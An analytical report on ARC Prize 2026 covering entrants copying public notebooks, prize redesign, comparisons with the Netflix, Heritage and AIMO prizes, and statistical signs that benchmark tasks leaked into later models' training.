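ARC Prize advised newcomers to copy a template or one of these entries, but a copied agent could still score poorly. Banwait started from Prime Agent, an open agent that had scored 95.5 on the public games using the commercial model Claude Opus 5 with no time limit. Banwait's adapted version had to run offline on one graphics processor and scored between 0.00 and 0.27 on the hidden games. In ten games, it restarted levels more than 350 times without completing any of them.

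Banwait then wrote ordinary code that turns each frame into a list of objects and their exact geometric relations. The code also outputs guesses about what each object does, labeled as guesses, and suggests a quick way to test each one. The final agent scored 16.53 on the hidden games. Banwait presents this as 13.7 times The Duck's score, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new code because the agent also used a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

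*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes an original agent that learns how each new game responds to its moves and keeps updating that knowledge as it plays. The agent scored 0.20 on the public leaderboard. Someone who resubmitted The Duck unchanged could have expected about six times that score.

Murad reported that tests on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly. Entrants who can't rely on their own tests have to learn more from hidden scores, so the settings in a published notebook are especially worth copying on this track.

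### How many entries copied NVARC?

The puzzle track had no milestone prizes, but its entrants had more to copy. ARC Prize had published all the winning 2025 solutions. NVARC released its training scripts, its settings, both its synthetic puzzle collections and the Kaggle notebooks for its two main solvers. A newcomer could fork those notebooks without training anything.

No one appears to have published a count of how many 2026 entries were forks of NVARC or of later notebooks. Scores alone would not reveal the number. About 95% of unchanged runs of NVARC's released model should score between 25% and 33%, based on the average and spread that Nguyen and Trinh measured. A team that scored 31% might have improved the model slightly, had a lucky run of the original, or written its own solver. Kaggle's records of forks would help, but they would miss anyone who pasted the code into a new notebook.

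The totals are also hard to interpret. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams made 98,208 entries across the two Kaggle contests, roughly six times the 2025 numbers. The average number of entries per team rose only from 10.4 to 11.6, so nearly all the growth came from additional teams. Ready-made code may have attracted many of them, but so may the addition of a second contest and better AI coding tools. The total may also count a team twice if it entered both contests.

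### AlexNot and NVARC in one score

Case and Danger's ensemble of AlexNot and NVARC scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, a result that combines old and new work. AlexNot alone solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks at $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger conclude that the ensemble works better than either part alone.

The released NVARC model alone averaged 28.96% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, so the ensemble scored about 2.6 points, or three tasks, higher.

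Three tasks is far fewer than 16, but AlexNot may still have done well on the hidden puzzles. NVARC probably solves many of the same ones, and an ensemble gains nothing from finding a correct answer twice. Each test grid also allows only two answers, so if AlexNot supplies one, NVARC can supply only one.

The gain is uncertain. An unchanged copy of NVARC would score at least 31.53% in about one run out of eleven, and the expected best score from seven runs is about 31.53%. If the ensemble's scores vary as much as NVARC's, its result is compatible with AlexNot having raised the score by six points or lowered it by one. It would take about five runs of each version for a true gain of 2.6 points to equal two standard errors. These estimates depend on Case and Danger having used the same version of NVARC as Nguyen and Trinh.

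Nguyen and Trinh reached an average of 31.72% just by training NVARC's model further on real ARC tasks. A leaderboard doesn't distinguish that result from the AlexNot ensemble's. AlexNot is a new kind of solver that costs almost nothing to run and produces reasoning a person can read, while Nguyen and Trinh's entry is NVARC's solver with more training.

### A fresh start that scored lower at first

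Nguyen and Trinh's other experiments suggest that NVARC's method was becoming hard to improve. They generated 95,993 synthetic puzzles, but adding them never produced a better model than training on real tasks alone, and their best average for NVARC's model remained 33.06%.

They made much more progress with general reasoning models. One of these, Qwen3.8-27B, first scored 26.81%, below the average for an unchanged copy of NVARC. An entrant who always kept the highest-scoring program might have given up on it. Nguyen and Trinh instead capped how long the model could think about each puzzle and gave every puzzle one long attempt before any got a second. After each answer, they also had the model write a program, which they checked against the worked examples. These changes, along with some further training on the model's own correct solutions, raised the score to 44.03%. Most of the gain came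 from how they ran the model, which others can copy from a notebook.

A larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reached 56.67% with about two-fifths of its specialized subnetworks removed to save memory. The low initial score resembles the temporary drop in the remedy experiment that kept groups stuck.

Part of the contest's progress in 2026 is probably also due to the companies that trained open models such as Qwen3.8-27B. ARC Prize had measured that model at 42.4% without the twelve-hour limit. Entrants who downloaded it therefore started with more puzzle-solving ability than NVARC's notebook offered, if they could make it run fast enough.

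### From the top score to the best write-up

ARC Prize changed how it would divide the $700,000 for the puzzle track. In a draft from before the March launch, it assigned most of the money to first place. By June, it had moved much of the money to a judged prize.

| ARC-AGI-2 prize | March draft | June page |
|---|---|---|
| First place by score | $425,000 | $75,000 |
| Second place | $50,000 | $50,000 |
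| Third place | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Fourth place | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Fifth place | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Sixth to eighth place, in total | none | $50,000 |
| Best write-up | none | $275,000 |
| Bonus for reaching 85% | $200,000 | $150,000 |

The June rules called the write-up award the Grand Prize. Judges would rate each write-up from 0 to 5 on six equally weighted criteria, and entrants had to attach all their code and other materials within seven days of the deadline.

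ARC Prize gave no reason for the change in either version, so calling it a response to copying would be a guess. It did explain in the draft that the prize for the top score was so large because 2026 would be the last year of ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle. The draft also made the first prize depend on an interview and on the "solution type", so the organizers had never intended to pay $425,000 for a score alone.

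The June rules made luck and small edits less valuable at the top. Under the draft rules, first place paid $375,000 more than second, and a single puzzle could have decided between them. The June rules cut the difference to $25,000. But they also paid eight places instead of five, which gave a slightly improved fork a better chance of winning something.

The bonus may have worked the same way. According to the June page, it would go to the first eligible solution to reach 85%, but Faisal reports that all four teams above that mark shared it. Unlike a bonus for only the first team, a shared bonus could reward a team for forking a notebook that had already passed the threshold, although there is no evidence that anyone did this in 2026.

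### The December results

The organizers released the results on December 4. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with a private score of 91.25%. Tufa Labs came second in that track and won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, with Chen second. The $700,000 prize for a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games remains unclaimed.

Chen's score is equivalent to solving 109.5 of the 120 private tasks. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 85% to 95%, so chance cannot explain the rise from 24% a year earlier. Chance could matter more for a team just above the 85% mark, because a program able to solve 82% of such puzzles would pass it about one time in five.

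The overall ranking seems to have reflected real differences between teams. The same two teams took the top two places in both contests, which would have been unlikely if the leaders had mostly been running near-identical copies and luck had decided their order.

EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the Grand Prize. Under the June rules, that prize depended on the judges' ratings of the write-up. Faisal puts Chen's total winnings at roughly $450,000, including money from the paper track. If the June amounts applied and the four teams split the bonus equally, only about $112,500 of that came from Chen's rank and bonus on the puzzle track.

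### What the winners built on

Forks of NVARC with minor edits could not have come close to 85%, so the four leading teams must have used something the 2025 code lacked. They may still have shared one main advance, such as an open model or a notebook from earlier in 2026. Faisal credits "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" in general terms and does not trace any winner's code to an earlier entry. The winning solutions are all open source, so researchers could compare them line by line, as Miu and colleagues did with the MATLAB programs.

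Better models probably explain part of the rise. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and a smaller model, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, at 81.7%. Kaggle entrants couldn't call a commercial model, but open models were improving too.

The code around a model can also greatly affect its score. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with software that lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Entrants can publish and copy software like this even when the model belongs to someone else. If a leading team shared a similar improvement during the contest, it could have raised many other scores at once.

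At least one entry took a different approach, using a model with 76 million parameters trained from scratch. It scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. NVARC's model is about 50 times larger and scored lower on average. A result like this may interest researchers more than another high score from a large model, but it ranks far below the leaders.

### The organizers' case and the objections

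ARC Prize's first listed goal is to have more researchers "exploring new ideas", and copying can help with that. An entrant on the games track needs an agent that loads a model offline, makes legal moves and finishes within nine hours. Someone who starts from working code can skip most of the work of building one and test an idea immediately. Reki's notebook is especially useful because each feature has its own switch, so anyone who forks it can turn off one feature and measure the difference.

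Tufa Labs' victory also suggests that a team can publish in June and still win in November. But this is only one case, and the team may have had unpublished improvements by then, as the ARChitects did after 2024.

Advising entrants to copy an existing entry may lead to fewer new ideas. Two of the first three milestone winners had the same basic design and ran the same model, and in Brackbill and Centola's experiment, people who could see the leading solutions tried fewer distinct ones. Later work on the ARC Prize, such as Banwait's agent and AlexNot, was more varied. The paper track also grew to 708 submissions; *ARC-AGI-3* reports 90 for 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, although people who only forked a notebook would have had little reason to write a paper, and AI tools have made papers easier to produce.

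Copying can also be unfair to the people who publish. Anyone who forked The Duck and beat Tufa Labs in November could have taken the $40,000 first prize without owing the team a share or credit. The milestone prizes compensate authors for publishing, but the amount doesn't depend on how useful their code turns out to be.

It is unclear whether paying for early publication sped up progress. The highest known score on the games track rose from 1.21 in June to 72.56 in the final results. But scores on the puzzle track also improved greatly without milestone prizes, and entrants on both tracks had access to better open models as the year went on.

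## Other prizes that made entrants share early

Before ARC Prize offered milestone prizes, the Netflix Prize, the Heritage Health Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Progress Prizes had rewarded entrants for revealing methods that rivals could still use to win. Entrants in the first two made predictions about films and patients. AIMO is much closer to ARC, because entrants submit notebooks that must solve a small hidden set of reasoning problems.

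### Netflix published methods but not code

In October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a system that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It scored each system by its error, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Netflix withheld more than 2.8 million ratings and divided them at random into a quiz set, whose scores everyone could see, and a test set that decided the prizes. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the test set, so a winner needed 0.8572 or less.

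Each year Netflix also offered a $50,000 Progress Prize for the best entry, if it beat the previous winner by at least 1%. Under Netflix's (2006) rules, the winner had to hand over its source code for checking, but Netflix would publish only a description of the method. The description had to be detailed enough for a practitioner to reproduce the results and had to analyze how the method improved on earlier winners. Rivals could learn what had worked but had to program it themselves. According to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*, a team could also decline the money and keep its method secret, as MindsAI did in the 2024 ARC contest.

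The team BellKor won the 2007 prize by improving on Cinematch by 8.43%. BellKor in BigChaos, a joint team with a former rival, won in 2008 with 9.44%. By 2009 the joint team had merged again to form BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, the first team to pass 10%.

Mergers were attractive because teams could average the predictions of many models. Rivals could also build models from the published descriptions and add them to their blends. But merging offered more than the descriptions did, because partners could share code and predictions that Netflix never published. So it is hard to say how much of the later progress came from the disclosure rule.

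The rules also gave competitors a reason to merge near the end. Once a quiz score passed the 10% mark, Netflix told all entrants that they had 30 days left. Many of them then merged into one team, The Ensemble. Engineering & Science's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (2010) is a first-hand account by a member of the team, which spanned 11 countries and was in first place with one day to go.

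BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos made its last submission 24 minutes before the Netflix Prize closed on July 26, 2009. The Ensemble submitted 20 minutes later and took the lead on the public leaderboard by 0.01%, according to Slashdot's *Netflix Prize Contest Ends, Down To the Wire*. On the test set, however, both teams scored 0.8567 to four decimal places. Ties went to the earlier submission, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the $1 million.

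Nearly three years of public quiz scores inflated the winning result very little. The winner's error was 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set (Feuerverger, 2012). Cinematch had almost the same gap at the start of the contest, with 0.9514 and 0.9525, although nobody had tuned it to the quiz scores. Measured against Cinematch on each set, the winner improved by 10.09% on the quiz ratings and 10.06% on the test ratings.

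Most of the improvement came before Netflix published any winner's description. Teams took one year to gain the first 8.43 percentage points and almost two more to gain the last 1.6. The final score is therefore poor evidence that disclosure caused most of the progress. However, the remaining errors were probably harder to remove, so the slower progress afterward doesn't show that disclosure was useless.

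### Heritage's leaders published and stayed ahead

The Heritage Provider Network, a California healthcare company, ran its contest on Kaggle from April 2011 to April 2013. Entrants used patients' insurance claims to predict how many days they would spend in the hospital the following year. The top prize was $3 million. The top two teams at each of three milestones had to publish papers about their methods. insideBIGDATA's *Health Datapalooza Forum* (2014) recommended all six papers to data scientists as a way to learn leading techniques.

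At the second milestone, first place paid $50,000 and second place $30,000. Under the rule, a team that accepted the money had to help its rivals compete for a prize at least 60 times larger, with more than a year still to go.

The leaders did not immediately lose their places after publishing. KDnuggets' *Heritage Provider Network Awards $80K to the Progress Prize Winners* (2012) reports that the same team won the first two milestones and that Willem Mestrom came second both times. The winning team's leader, David Vogel, said that "at least a dozen contenders" had models accurate enough to win by then.

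Scores were already close in June 2011, before the first milestone, so the first milestone papers can't have started this crowding. KDnuggets' *Heritage Health Prize final data* (2011) reports that entrants had made a little over 200 submissions by then, and that the 100th was only 4% worse than the leader. Hospital stays depend on much that insurance claims don't record, so even quite different models may have reached similar limits.

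Opera Solutions, a former leader, was eighth at the second milestone. Rivals may have overtaken it, or its public scores may have overstated its accuracy. Overfitting was possible, since Moritz Hardt used this contest's leaderboard to demonstrate the boosting attack.

As in the Netflix contest, the leaders merged. HealthLeaders describes the final winner, POWERDOT, as a group of former rivals who had won progress prizes separately. So the people who had published the winning methods shared the final award, and no outsider used their papers to beat them. The papers may have helped them choose partners by showing whose models differed most from their own. POWERDOT received $500,000 because no team reached the accuracy required for the full $3 million.

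### A shared notebook helps the first AIMO winner

XTX Markets, a trading firm, launched the AIMO Prize in November 2023 to encourage the open development of AI for mathematics. Its first Kaggle contest followed in 2024. Notebooks had to solve 50 hidden problems for the public leaderboard and another 50 for the private one. All the answers were integers, so Kaggle could check them automatically.

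XTX Markets' published terms required prizewinners to release their code, methodology, data and model parameters. Rivals in later rounds could therefore start from a winner's trained model without retraining it. The first contest also had a prize for sharing a strong notebook early.

The winning team, Numina, used one such notebook, Abdur Rafae's "public prize notebook", for its initial submissions, according to Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* (2024). Numina's own early models reasoned only in words and solved at most 8 of the 50 public problems. Rafae's notebook prompted the team to train its model to write and run Python code as it worked.

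Even with working code available, the team misunderstood why the notebook did well. The notebook's title named MMOS, a collection of training examples, so the team trained on it and got up to 16 problems right. Those examples contained only one program per problem, which wasn't enough for harder problems. The team later realized that the notebooks were running a different model, which could reason and run code over several steps. It then built training data for that approach, and its final entry solved 29 of the 50 private problems.

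Rafae's notebook clearly influenced Numina's winning entry, but the team might have reached the same method without it. Numina based much of its training on published research, including Microsoft's work on models that use programming tools. It also had to solve a problem with the notebook, whose scores varied too much from one run to the next.

The team guarded against overfitting by choosing models on four other sets of problems, the largest of which had 754. If a program solves 58% of problems like the 50 public ones, its score on those 50 has a standard error of about 3.5 problems.

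### New problems and better open models

Each AIMO round used new problems, and the organizers made them harder as models improved.

| Round | Difficulty of the problems | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|
| AIMO 1 (2024) | Between two US high-school contests, AMC 12 and AIME | 29/50 (private) |
| AIMO 2 (2025) | National olympiad | 34/50 (private) |
| AIMO 3 (2026) | Up to International Mathematical Olympiad | 46/50 (leaderboard) |

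Because the problems were new, nobody could gain simply by copying answers from an earlier round, but the scores are also hard to compare. The rise from 29 to 34 probably understates progress, since the second set was harder.

A team from NVIDIA won the second round. Salian reports in *Math Test?* that its entry did better on the private problems than on the public ones. This is reassuring, though at that level of accuracy, chance alone would typically produce a difference of almost five problems between two random sets of 50. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes a model that could run code, as Numina's did, and a way of training it to compare several candidate solutions and pick the most promising. The team released its code, models and whole training dataset.

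By the third round, however, entrants could start with a better model than the previous winner's. Lean Zulip's *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025) noted that the top public score had reached 38 out of 50 by December 1, 2025, months before the contest ended. Many entrants used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. In *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), an AIMO 3 entrant reports solving an average of 39.3 problems with that model, without any further training, but only 31.0 with the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

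Nitarach built on a public notebook that a Kaggle user had advertised as scoring 44/50. Nitarach's version made eight attempts at each problem and took a weighted vote among the answers. Its scores over 21 runs ranged from 34 to 42, so none reached 44. The two notebooks were not identical, but the difference in scores is what one would expect if people tend to advertise their luckiest run.

Nitarach then tried to improve the program in more than 20 experiments, for instance by giving the eight attempts different instructions. None reliably helped. Telling the model to write code first scored 41 on one run, which looked like an improvement, but only 38 and 34 on repeat runs. An entrant who stopped after the first run could have published a worse notebook as an upgrade.

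### Luck and the AIMO 3 shake-up

Nitarach concluded that the best use of the remaining submissions was to rerun the unchanged program and hope for a high score, and compared each submission to a lottery ticket. Rerunning a program mainly improves a single team's public score. But when many teams enter similar notebooks, luck can also decide the private ranking.

If 200 teams each enter one run of a notebook with the average and spread that Nitarach measured, the best of them should score about 44. A team whose program averages two problems more, with the same spread, would reach 44 only about one time in 18, so the best copy would probably beat it.

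In *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, Nakago (2026), another AIMO 3 entrant, similarly attributes a big shake-up in the final results to the highly variable scores of the best public notebook. In the talk's hypothetical example, 200 teams submit a high-variance program and four of them reach 45. Nobody seems to have published a count of the actual copies.

Some of the luck came from the contest's design. Notebooks received the problems one at a time, in random order, and had five hours for all 50. A notebook that spent too long on hard problems early had less time for easy ones later. Numina had complained about the same effect in the first round. Nakago says that notebooks that managed their time aggressively scored lower on average, but their scores varied more, which gave them a better chance of a winning score.

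Some shake-up was likely anyway, since a program that solves 80% of such problems would typically score four problems higher or lower on one random set of 50 than on another.

The largest prize, about $1.59 million, required solving 47 of the 50 private problems, and no entrant did. Yet the organizers found that when gpt-oss-120b made 20 attempts at each problem, it got at least one right answer on about 45.5 of them. With 100 attempts, the figure rose to about 49. The model could often find the right answer, but entrants' programs couldn't reliably pick it out from the wrong ones. A shared notebook that could do this reliably could have raised many scores at once.

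A correct answer to a new problem may also depend on a fragile method. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) turns olympiad problems into templates and changes details such as the lengths of a triangle's sides. It reports that these variants can systematically mislead strong models, including GPT-5.2.

In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest with a different format, in which experts grade proofs for six olympiad-style problems. Entrants can use only models from three fully open families. Guessing the right integer will no longer earn full credit, but with only six problems, the choice of problems may affect scores even more.

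### Comparing the three prizes

Early sharing most clearly helped the best score in the first AIMO contest, where the winning team named the notebook that had changed its approach. The best Netflix score also improved after the first required publication, but mergers and further work could explain that. In the Heritage contest, the leaders, who teamed up, seem to have benefited most. None of the three contests offers good evidence that sharing lowered the best score.

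Scores bunched near the top in all three contests, but for different reasons. In the Netflix contest, two large blends of models tied. Heritage entrants were already close together before any milestone winner had published. Copied code is a more likely cause in AIMO 3, where teams could run a strong public notebook unchanged. But many teams would have had similar scores without the notebook, because they had downloaded the same model.

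Netflix Prize entrants scored almost the same on ratings for which they had received no feedback. That result helps little in judging ARC, whose test is far smaller, or AIMO, whose sets of 50 problems are smaller still. The winner of the second AIMO contest did well on new problems, and the rankings in the third changed a lot, but neither result is enough to show whether entrants had overfitted.

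Three prizes cannot establish what early sharing does in general. Unlike the TopCoder experiment, Netflix, Heritage and AIMO had no comparison group without access to rivals' work, and their entrants also gained over time from better models, faster computers or new partners. The contests required entrants to publish different things, from a written description to a complete trained model, so even a clear difference in results could have several causes. Famous prizes may also be unrepresentative because they attract many skilled teams, whose scores can be close even if nobody copies.

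## Signs that published tasks and solutions have reached later models

Tasks, code and write-ups from a contest stay online after it closes, and AI companies may collect them to train new models. Unlike a person who forks a notebook, a company that trains on much of the web may not know which contest material it has used. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so they have to look for signs of that material in what the model writes and how it scores.

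### Four routes into a model

Published material reaches later models most directly when developers train on public tasks. OpenAI included part of ARC's public training set when it trained o3. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that MindsAI pretrained its 2024 model on the public evaluation tasks. Anyone is free to use these tasks, but a model's score on tasks it has trained on is not evidence that it can solve new ones. ARC Prize also publishes solutions online, including models' answers to the public puzzles and a program that scores 100% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human players' moves.

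Published tasks can also reach models less directly, through synthetic tasks modeled on them. By the end of 2024, researchers had released a collection of 400,000 ARC-like puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could produce far more. A model invents puzzles similar to the public ones and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, a hidden task may closely resemble one the model has practiced, even though nobody leaked it.

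Models built on published weights can inherit the effects of either kind of training. If a team releases a model trained on the public evaluation tasks, other developers may build on it without knowing this. Their models would then get inflated scores on those tasks, even if the developers never downloaded the tasks themselves.

Companies receive the semi-private tasks when ARC Prize tests their models. The prompt contains the worked examples and the test input but not the correct output. A company that kept the prompt would still need to solve the puzzle before training on the answer, though a strong model could check its proposed rule against the examples. ARC Prize doesn't let models search the web during these tests, because a search could leak the tasks. It also tests some outside programs on rented computers, after checking that their code doesn't record sensitive information.

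### Color codes that Gemini 3 wasn't given

The clearest direct evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are ARC's colors for those digits, although its prompt contained only digits. Two different colors picked at random from ARC's ten would both match about once in 90 tries. The model is also unlikely to have taken the colors from the standard computer terminal codes, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

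ARC Prize published only one such line and did not report how often the model used the right or wrong colors, but coincidence is still a poor explanation. The model could have learned the colors from the public tasks, a notebook that draws them, or an article about them.

The line doesn't show that this training raised the model's score. Knowing that 3 means green does little to help a model find a puzzle's rule, though a model that has learned the colors may also have learned what kinds of rules to expect. ARC Prize believes that such knowledge does help, but can't tell whether companies trained for the benchmark on purpose.

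ARC Prize uses the term "knowledge overfitting" for when a model can solve hidden tasks because its training covered that type of puzzle thoroughly. Such a model may do much worse on an unfamiliar type. ARC Prize acknowledges that the models are adapting to new tasks to some extent, but how far that ability reaches is disputed.

### The ten-point rule

A model that has trained on the public tasks should score higher on them than on equally hard hidden ones. In 2024, ARC Prize applied this test to a second leaderboard, for programs that could use the internet and commercial models. It considered a result overfit if the public and semi-private scores differed by more than 10 percentage points.

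The table shows the seven results that Chollet and colleagues list. Ekin Akyürek's team used test-time training, while Jeremy Berman and Ryan Greenblatt wrote programs that call language models. The other four results come from commercial models given a simple prompt. If the 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks were random samples of equal difficulty, any gap between the public and semi-private scores would be due to chance. The last column gives the standard deviation of that chance gap.

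| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap (points) | Chance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek's team | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 | 5.5 |
| Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1.0 | 5.5 |
| o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 2.9 |

Only Akyürek's team exceeded the limit. ARC Prize listed the result anyway and gave the team's paper second prize. If the two sets were equally hard, chance would produce a gap of at least 15.3 points in either direction only about once in 200 tries.

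But the public tasks were probably easier, since the other six systems averaged 3.6 points higher on them. Subtracting that leaves the team with a gap of 11.7 points, which has about a 3% probability of arising by chance for any one system and roughly a 20% probability of arising for at least one of seven independent systems. The 3.6-point correction may also be too small, because a program that solves about half the tasks may gain more from easier tasks than one that solves 5% of them.

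A gap that chance and difficulty can't explain could come from tuning rather than from a model's training data. Developers can test a program on the public tasks as often as they like and keep the settings that work best. This would raise the public score even if the underlying model had never seen an ARC puzzle.

The ten-point rule is also not very sensitive. If prior exposure raised a program's public score from 50% to 55%, the rule would detect it only about one time in five. The rule would also wrongly flag an unexposed program that solves half of each set on average about 7% of the time, or 13% if the public tasks were 3.6 points easier.

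### Harder tasks or earlier exposure?

When ARC Prize decides whether to accept a score from an outside program, it now uses a different limit for each version of the benchmark on the gap between the program's public and semi-private scores. The limit is 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3.

The ARC-AGI-2 limit is very tight for two sets of 120 tasks, even if the sets are equally hard. If scores on the two sets differ by chance about as much as they would on random sets, a program that has never seen the tasks and solves half of such puzzles would fail this check nearly two times in three. One that solves 90% would still fail more than four times in ten. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of contamination.

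ARC Prize's documents on ARC-AGI-3 differ on which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3*, from April 2026, describes the hidden games as significantly harder than the public ones for both people and AI. The current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize now expects higher scores on the semi-private games. It may have changed its view after testing more models. But if the expected direction of the gap between public and semi-private scores depends on those models' results, the gap is no longer an independent check on them.

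Comparing two programs' gaps is one way to separate difficulty from exposure. The difference in difficulty accounts for roughly the same number of points in each gap, so if one gap is 15 points and the other is 5, something else must explain about 10 points. In the 2024 results, the gap for Akyürek's team was 10.4 points larger than Berman's and 16.3 points larger than Greenblatt's. However, the standard error of each comparison could be nearly 8 points, and the program with the smaller gap may itself use a model trained on the public tasks.

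A small gap between public and semi-private scores does not prove that a test is clean either. ARC Prize warns that a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked, because the semi-private score then catches up with the public one. Training on synthetic data can also raise both scores equally. Matching the two sets more closely makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the public tasks better practice for the semi-private ones, so the comparison becomes worse at detecting knowledge overfitting.

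### Score gaps since 2025

Poetiq, an AI startup, builds systems in which commercial models write and correct a program for each puzzle. In November 2025 it reported a score above 60% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). ARC Prize later verified 54% on hidden tasks for a Poetiq system that used Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq's public results came from several combinations of models, so the two scores may come from different systems. Even if they came from the same system, chance alone would typically produce a drop of about six points.

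Poetiq said it had never trained its system on ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but it couldn't rule out that the underlying models had been trained on them. It expected its score to drop on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1, where many language models do much worse than on the public ones. The Decoder considers contamination the likely cause of this gap, but the public tasks are also easier.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a similar gap in July 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a semi-private score of 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and shows that the model solved about 95% of the 120 public tasks. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. On ARC-AGI-1, the model solved about 99% of the public tasks and scored 97.5% on the semi-private ones. That gap is small, but scores so close to 100% leave little room for a larger one.

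Another approach is to test a model on a similar private benchmark. At release, Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, it scored 43.4 and statistically tied with two other models, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles without using the exact games. The results fit that explanation, but the two benchmarks may require different skills, and a statistical tie doesn't rule out a real difference.

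The test setup can also affect scores more than most suspected contamination does, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results showed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, raised its best score on the semi-private games from 62.7% to 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves. The games were the same, so differences in exposure or difficulty can't explain the 37-point gain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game with OpenAI's setup, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had gotten past the first. Comparing public and hidden scores is therefore only useful if both come from the same setup.

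### Playing with another model's notes

An experiment from August 2026 shows how much a model's score on public tasks can rise when it is given information about the test in advance. Ashpreet Bedi of the software company Agno released the ARC-AGI-Arcade, in which AI agents play the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and write a manual for each. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports the results of giving other models the manuals that GPT-5.6 had written for the same games.

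| Model | Without manuals | With GPT-5.6's manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.33 | 96.42 |
| Grok 4.6 | 37.40 | 89.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.92 | 83.46 (unfinished run) |

The manuals explain the rules of each game. According to one, clicking a red block reverses gravity and uses up the block, and a striped block is deadly only on its striped side. ARC-AGI-3 withholds such rules to test whether an agent can discover them, so an agent that reads them first already has much of the solution.

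The scoring formula magnifies this advantage. An agent's score on a level is the ratio of the human number of moves to its own, squared, up to a cap. Suppose people typically need 30 moves, and an agent spends 30 moves working out the rules and 30 more carrying out its plan. Its score is (30/60)², or 25%. If a manual lets it skip the first 30 moves, it scores 100% with no improvement in its ability to plan or learn.

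Bedi argues that the manuals transferred understanding rather than stored solutions. The game lf52 had more documentation than any other, yet Gemini still got stuck on its sixth level. In another game, Gemini crossed a diagonal in 7 clicks after reading a description by GPT-5.6, which had needed 18. These examples are good evidence that Gemini wasn't just replaying a list of moves. But the rules it used came from GPT-5.6's play of the same games, so its high score doesn't show that it could have discovered those rules itself.

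Gemini's score without manuals, 37.33, is a better measure of how well it learns an unfamiliar game. The published runs don't test whether the manuals taught a more general skill, which Bedi could do by giving a model the manuals for 24 games and having it play the 25th. Bedi states that all the scores come from public games and that the hidden games are the main basis for evaluation.

The same thing could happen unnoticed if a company trained a model on manuals or recorded games like these. The model would start each public game with the rules already in its weights, and its score would look like one achieved without help. This is one reason ARC Prize never includes scores from the public games on its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

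The official leaderboard also excludes software designed for these games. In ARC Prize's tests, one such program raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize takes this as evidence that such software does not carry over to unfamiliar games. But neither game is among the three that ARC Prize says the designers worked from, so the example mainly shows how uneven the benefit can be. Excluding the software also doesn't prevent a company from training the model itself on similar games.

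GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15 in the Arcade on its first run, without any earlier manuals, compared with 7.8% in the official test. The setup matters here too, because Bedi's agent kept notes and could run Python code, while the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder. The gap alone therefore doesn't show extreme overfitting to the public games.

### Claude Fable 5 and data retention

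In June 2026, Anthropic's terms for Claude Fable 5 required data retention, which ARC Prize's rules prohibited. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under those terms but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

The delay appears to have been short. When Opus 5 came out in late July, The Decoder reported that it scored far higher than Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, which implies that Fable 5 had been tested by then. It is unclear whether Anthropic waived the requirement or ARC Prize found another way to run the test.

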